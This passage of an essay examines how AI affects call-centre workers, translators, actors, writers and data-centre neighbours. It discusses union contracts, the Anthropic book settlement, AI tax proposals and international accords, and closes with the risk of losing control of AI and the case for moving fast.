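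Revelio Labs found that call centres in middle-income countries have stalled or shrunk since ChatGPT's release, while other office work in the same countries has kept growing. Before then, the two had moved together. If offshoring fully explained the call-centre jobs lost in rich countries, call centres in middle-income countries should have grown. A general slump or higher interest rates would probably have hurt both kinds of work, which suggests a cause specific to call centres, and AI is the obvious candidate. The evidence for AI's role is still only the timing. Even where the industry's total employment is growing, as in the Philippines, AI may have displaced some workers or slowed hiring.

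The prospects for those who leave are poor. Of the workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs, only 10.8% moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. AI can help those who stay. In one study reported by The Straits Times, an AI assistant raised the number of problems support workers solved per hour by 15%, and the least experienced workers gained the most. But if customers do not have more problems to solve, an employer can handle the same work with fewer people.

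Altman's forecast has not come true. The workers' more modest fear, that their trade would shrink, has come true worldwide but not yet in the Philippines. Filipino workers still have good reason to worry, because the United States is considering measures to keep call-centre jobs at home, which would hurt them regardless of AI's effects.

Filipino call centre workers are badly placed to resist either threat. The Star's *Lacking job security, Filipino call centre workers face AI threat* (2024) quotes a workers' advocate as saying that the industry has no unions and that employers summarily dismiss people when a client is dissatisfied. Clients could also get around a strike by sending calls to another country, even more easily than shipping lines sent containers from Tilbury to Rotterdam. The workers may stand to lose a lot, but opposition also carries a large risk and has little chance of success.

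### Translators, illustrators and voice actors

Translators, illustrators and voice actors expect AI to take some of their commissions and lower the pay for those that remain. They have the same grounds for expecting losses as the labourers who watched Patterson's threshing machine, because customers can now get a translation, a picture or a spoken recording without paying anyone to make it.

The main employment studies cannot show how much people in these three trades have lost. Many of them are freelancers, and the American payroll study counts only full-time employees. The Danish study covers 11 occupations, but none of these trades. Even a good count of workers could miss the harm. Hand-loom weavers became more numerous while their earnings collapsed, so the figures that matter most are fees and hours of paid work.

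The eBay research shows why it is also hard to infer translators' and illustrators' losses from how much people use AI. Sellers gained a lot from automatic translation, but few would have paid a translator to rewrite a listing for a cheap second-hand item. Much of what AI translates or draws is work that nobody would otherwise have commissioned, and the losses come from the smaller part that people used to pay for.

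Translators and illustrators have different options for keeping work. A translator can specialise in contracts or medical documents, where mistakes have serious consequences and clients want a person to take responsibility. Translators can also be paid to check a machine's work, but checking a text takes less time than translating it, so this will support as many people only if there is much more text to check. An illustrator with a recognisable style may keep the clients who want that style, unless a machine can imitate it.

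Voice actors can have to compete with copies of their own voices, much as musicians in the 1940s competed with their own records. Like those musicians, they have bargaining power while studios need new performances. They have reason to bargain early, because they will have less power once a studio can produce a convincing voice from old recordings.

Many artists would object even if they lost no income, because companies trained AI on their work without their consent. It is very plausible that some commissions will disappear, but it is not yet clear whether most people in these trades will lose their living.

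### Residents near data centres

People who live near a planned data centre mostly fear for their homes. Data centres hold thousands of computers that run day and night. Their cooling fans and backup generators make noise, and the buildings need a great deal of electricity. Some also use a lot of water.

Residents who expect a data centre to be noisy can often check within months of its opening, by comparing noise levels before and after. The noise depends on the site's design and the distance to the nearest house, so the same prediction can be right in one town but not in another. The effect on electricity bills is harder to judge. A large new customer can raise prices by competing for a limited supply of power, or by requiring new lines that everyone pays for. It can also lower each household's share of the cost of the existing grid. Fuel prices and storm damage affect bills too, so a rise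 after a data centre opens does not prove that the data centre caused it. Data centres also store files and deliver video, so not all of the harm is due to AI.

Opposition has a better chance of protecting these residents than of protecting a translator. A data centre usually needs local permission, attending a hearing takes little effort, and the people affected already live near one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a data centre would do a household 70 units of harm through noise and 30 through higher bills. If the town refuses it and the company builds in the next county on the same grid, the household avoids the noise but still pays the higher bills, so f in the earlier inequality, the share of harm avoided, is 0.7. For a translator, f is zero, because the same AI can run from either site.

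The refusal may only move the noise elsewhere. If the new site is empty land, the move reduces the total harm. If it is a poorer town that needs the tax revenue and cannot afford a lawyer, the first town has protected itself by shifting the harm to the second. Residents who dislike the noise can sell their houses and leave, but at a lower price if buyers dislike it too.

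## Legitimacy, compensation and consent in AI deployment

Some people whose work AI threatens already have agreements about it. US screenwriters and actors have contracts that limit how studios use AI, and one AI company has agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. Most call-centre workers, freelance translators and graduates looking for a first job have no comparable agreements.

### What writers and actors agreed to

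When Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, the writers feared that studios would have AI write a first draft and then hire a writer only to revise it, for a much lower fee. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) quotes Mike Schur, a television writer on the writers' bargaining committee, who imagined the studios telling writers "we don't need you".

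The contract that the Writers Guild of America (WGA) won in 2023 removes most of what studios would save by using AI-generated scripts, without banning AI. According to WGA's *Know Your Rights*, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat and pay them as the first writer. It must also disclose any AI material it provides, and it cannot require a writer to use AI. Studios could still need fewer writers if those who choose to use AI work faster.

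The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, bargained mainly over digital replicas, computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness. With a few exceptions, a producer needs the performer's consent for each use and must describe that use in reasonably specific terms. But SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* acknowledges that producers can refuse to hire anyone who declines to be scanned. An unknown actor who needs the job has much less choice than a star who can say no and still find work.

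Both unions signed new contracts in 2026. The actors' terms below come mostly from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

| | 2023 contracts | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written scripts | Writers receive first-writer pay and terms | None |
| Digital replicas of actors | Consent for most uses, with 48 hours' notice before a scan | Rules also cover replicas made from ordinary footage. Dubbing into another language needs consent on films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 |
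| Wholly synthetic performers | Studios must notify the union and bargain | Studios do not intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" |
| Licensing work to train AI | No right to refuse | Studios must notify the union and discuss the licence if asked |

The 2026 contract also bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike if that use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work. Cinema musicians lost their power to strike when recorded sound could replace them, and this clause protects actors from losing theirs to replicas.

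SAG-AFTRA was expected to propose a "Tilly Tax", nicknamed after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A production using a synthetic performer would have paid a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. Studio sources told TheWrap that the proposal was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*).

A payment that large would have worked almost like a ban. Suppose a human actor costs $1,000 and a synthetic one costs $100. A $1,000 payment would raise the cost of the synthetic performer to $1,100, so no studio would use one just to save money, and the fund would receive little. A $450 payment would still save the studio $450 and would give the fund money to distribute. The larger payment protects jobs, while the smaller one shares the gains from replacing workers, as the musicians' royalty on records did.

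The unions instead got a procedure under which SAG-AFTRA can seek damages from an arbitrator if it disagrees with a studio about a synthetic performer. The damages can exceed a human actor's pay. TheWrap reports that the contract does not define "significant additional value". The union expects the process to take about a month and hopes that the delay and uncertainty will deter studios from using synthetic performers. That may work while such performers are a novelty, but a few rulings in the studios' favour would remove much of the uncertainty.

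These terms will last until mid-2030. Contracts usually run for three years, but the writers' negotiators accepted a fourth in exchange for money for their health fund, according to WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*. The companies will contribute at least $280 million more to the fund over the life of the contract. The trade was reasonable for members who needed health cover, but AI could change a lot before the writers can strike over AI again.

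*Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reported that more than 90% of the actors who voted approved their deal, but only about 19% of eligible members voted. So only about 17% of eligible members voted yes. Those who did not vote may have been content or may have thought their votes would not matter.

Other actors get different terms. Under the television animation contract, producers must notify the union and bargain over any synthetic voice, even for a character that isn't human, according to SAG-AFTRA (2025). Voice actors on non-union jobs have no such protection. Under the dubbing rule, an American actor on a production that starts shooting from July 2027 will be able to refuse to let a machine dub a performance into German. The German voice actor who would otherwise have had the work will have no say and, like the "B" men on the Pacific docks,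 will depend on a bargain that other people make.

### Training on creative work

None of the Hollywood unions won the right to refuse AI training in 2023, and the 2026 contracts entitle them only to notice and a discussion. The actors' clause applies when a producer sells a licence to an unaffiliated company to train a commercial system open to the public, so it would not require a studio to notify anyone if it trained a private model on its own films.

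Authors have received more, though through a lawsuit. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of authors' books to train its chatbot Claude was fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. But he found that the company had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial could set the damages.

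After fees and costs, that comes to about $3,127 for each of the 440,490 works claimed, as calculated in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If a publisher still holds the rights, the default is an equal split, so the author gets about $1,560. The first payments, about 70% of the total, were due in the week of 23 November 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

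Some authors objected that this was too little. The payment is about four times the $750 that Writer Beware gives as the common award in copyright cases, but only 2% of the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. Leaving aside legal costs, accepting was the better choice for an author who expected $750 at best, but opting out to sue had a higher expected payoff for one who saw more than a 2% chance of winning the maximum. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits.

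The settlement covers only 482,460 works, about 7% of the 7 million pirated books, though that total may include duplicates. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Some authors lost their payment because their publisher had failed to register the book. One publisher, Macmillan, has offered to compensate its authors for the loss.

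The money also compensates authors for piracy, not for training or lost work. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that bought one copy of each book could train on them all and owe the authors nothing more. An author who loses commissions receives the same amount per book as one whose sales are growing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* explains that authors gave up only past claims and can still sue over what the AI produces.

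As of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). An Anthropic lawyer overstated the status of Alsup's fair-use ruling in July 2026 by saying it "remains the law today". The Authors Guild points out that, among the authors in the case, the ruling on training applies only to the three who brought it.

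In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on AI training and fair use, and the copyright owner won. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, had built a legal search tool using material derived from Thomson Reuters's summaries of court rulings (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Madigan (2026), writing for a copyright owners' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the reasoning should still worry companies like OpenAI. In October the writers' and actors' unions joined the American Federation of Musicians, which led the recording bans of the 1940s, in backing the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and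 Microsoft.

Requiring permission for training would create less of a holdout problem than giving every worker a veto over a machine, because an AI company can leave out one novelist's books with little loss. For the same reason, the company would pay very little for any one author's books, so authors would need to bargain together to get a good price.

### Proposals to share the gains

Contracts and lawsuits help people who have a union or a copyright. To help everyone else, several people have proposed taxing AI or the companies that profit from it.

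In 2017 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested taxing robots that replace workers. Former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers objected that it made no sense to single out robots when many other technologies also save labour, and that such a tax would shrink the gains available to share. His objection is strong against a tax on each replaced worker but weaker against a general tax on profits. A tax on each replaced worker would also require officials to work out which jobs machines had taken.

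In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the idea of a "token tax", under which AI companies would pay the government perhaps 3% of their revenue from the use of their models. If that revenue were $100 billion a year, the tax would raise $3 billion. Divided equally among some 270 million American adults, that would be about $11 each. The same money could instead cover the typical lifetime loss of $220,000 for about 13,600 long-serving workers who lost their jobs. A tax this small could therefore compensate a limited number of displaced workers, but it could not give everyone a meaningful share of the gains.

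Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a much larger public fund in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would give it shares worth 2.5% of their value each year, landowners would pay a similar tax in cash, and the fund would pay every adult citizen. Nobody would have to prove that they had lost a job to AI. The public would own the shares before most of the losses occurred, which partly solves the commitment problem that ended Trade Adjustment Assistance, though a later legislature could still spend the fund on other things or stop adding to it. Shareholders and landowners would have reason to oppose it.

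Equal payments to everyone would still leave a displaced translator worse off than a neighbour who kept a job. Wage insurance addresses this better because it pays people according to how much their wages have fallen. But the best evidence of harm from AI so far concerns young people whom employers did not hire. They have no previous wage to insure, so they would need other help, such as subsidised first jobs or training.

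### Who decides

In a summer 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited. Yet nearly three-quarters would let AI help them at least a little with everyday tasks. Mokyr's distinction between markets and votes helps explain how both can be true. People who use a chatbot add to the demand for it, but they can't register an objection to AI in hiring or warfare by giving it up. High usage is therefore poor evidence that people approve of how companies deploy AI. The survey question was about AI in general, so the result doesn't show opposition to any particular use either.

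Data centres are an exception, because local governments often have to approve them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large proposed data centre. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed far less water. Residents worried about water got much of what they wanted, but those who objected to the data centre's electricity use did not.

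Decisions about the most powerful models are made much further from the people they affect. In late September 2026, leading technology companies signed an accord after a White House meeting. They called it "morally binding" and promised to "self-police", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). Companies that police themselves may behave well, but the people they affect have no way to force them to.

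French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a broader meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and build ways to shut down models under their control. Governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, but the text published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each.

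Workers had little visible part in the Paris Call. Macron described the 50 or so participants as heads of state and government, leaders of the largest AI laboratories, researchers and experts. No union signed it. The text mentions employees only as possible whistleblowers and contains no commitments on jobs or pay.

That is partly defensible, because the meeting was about dangerous misuse and loss of control over AI, and elected governments can speak for their workers without a union present. But a decision has more legitimacy if those making it have heard from the people subject to it. The companies that stand to profit were present and signed in their own names. Only governments represented workers, and no government represented the many call-centre workers in the Philippines, which is on neither list of signatories.

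### Where the comparison with earlier machines fails

AI may affect many occupations at once. When AT&T replaced its telephone operators, growing offices and restaurants hired young women who would once have become operators. These employers could not have hired so many if typing and restaurant work had been shrinking too. Call-centre workers who change jobs often move into other customer service, sales or office work, much of which AI can also do. If those jobs shrink as well, each worker's loss (L in the earlier inequality) will be larger, and people will have better reason to resist.

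Broad losses could also make resistance more effective. The croppers were a small trade in a country where few men could vote. If AI threatened the livelihoods of a third of the electorate, politicians would have a strong reason to offer compensation before unrest began. However, the evidence so far shows no losses on that scale, so they remain a forecast.

A second difference is that creators and users help to make AI. The croppers contributed nothing to the shearing frame, but a translator's published work may have trained the system that now competes with her. That gives her a claim even if she never loses a commission, because the company benefited from work she did not agree to provide. The nearest historical case is that of recording musicians, whose records took work from live players. Musicians could stop making records, but AI companies already have most of what people have written,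 so withholding new work affects only future models.

Opponents of AI also have less they can obstruct. The longshoremen could close a port, and farm labourers could break the threshing machine in the next field. A call-centre worker in Manila cannot reach the data centre that runs her replacement, and her employer can move the work abroad. Actors and writers are unusual because studios still need them and they have strong unions. Their contracts show what organised workers can win, but they are poor evidence of what workers with neither advantage could win.

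### An objection that money cannot answer

Some critics fear that AI will harm everyone, for instance because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The signatories in Paris also listed loss of control among the risks they wanted to manage. In September 2026, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

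A buyout cannot answer this objection. When employers paid the longshoremen to accept machines, the money went to the people who would bear most of the loss. If AI has some chance of killing or disempowering everyone, paying one group doesn't lower that chance, even for the people paid. The risk also falls on children and on people in countries that have no part in developing AI, and none of them can consent or leave.

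Evidence that a system is safe, or measures that make it safer, would answer an objection about safety. The use of calf lymph was such a measure, and it answered the fear of catching syphilis from vaccination. The shutdown mechanisms promised in Paris are at least the right kind of response, although without shared limits each company still decides how much risk is too much.

The historical cases are a poor guide to whether critics who fear losing control of AI are right. Hand spinners could watch a jenny do their work, but nobody has seen people lose control of an AI more capable than they are. It would be wrong to trust today's warnings because the spinners' forecast came true, or to dismiss them because fears about other machines proved false. Compensating every displaced worker would meet one objection to AI, but it would not address the concern about losing control.

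### The case for moving fast

Delaying AI can also harm people. Amodei argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, slowing AI would lead to the deaths of patients who, like displaced workers, are absent from the bargaining. The governments and companies that signed the Paris Call also described AI as an "unprecedented" source of economic, scientific and social progress.

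This is a good argument against delaying medical AI, but it is weaker for other uses, because a month spent arguing over a synthetic actor doesn't delay a cure. Most forms of compensation also cause little delay, since a government can let companies deploy AI immediately and tax the profits later. Farmers could have adopted the tomato harvester just as quickly if there had been a fund for the pickers.

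The medical argument is harder to weigh against a risk to everyone, because the same general models may bring both the cures and the danger. Suppose a year's delay led to a million more deaths worldwide. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives overall, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.0125 percentage points. That is a small reduction, so even people who think disaster unlikely could reasonably favour waiting. But the delay has to be used to make AI safer. If only the most careful developers stopped, others might take the lead and the risk could rise.

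Supporters of moving fast on AI warn that a country that slows down will lose both jobs and military power to rivals, and the Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Competition did defeat some earlier opponents of new technology. When London's dockers refused containers, the ships went to Felixstowe and Rotterdam.

Companies' threats to leave a country are less convincing when a rule applies to what they sell there, wherever they make it. A government that required consent for digital replicas in every film shown in its cinemas would give studios no reason to move abroad. Taxes on sales within a country are also harder to escape than taxes on developing models there.

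Competition between countries is a reason to hurry, but the risk of losing control of AI also makes it a reason for rivals to seek agreement. Being first would not protect a country from a system it could not control. If two countries would both prefer to slow down together but fear slowing down alone, they will race unless each can check what the other is doing. An agreement without the United States and China cannot stop that race, but it can give its members shared tests and warnings that a later agreement could use.
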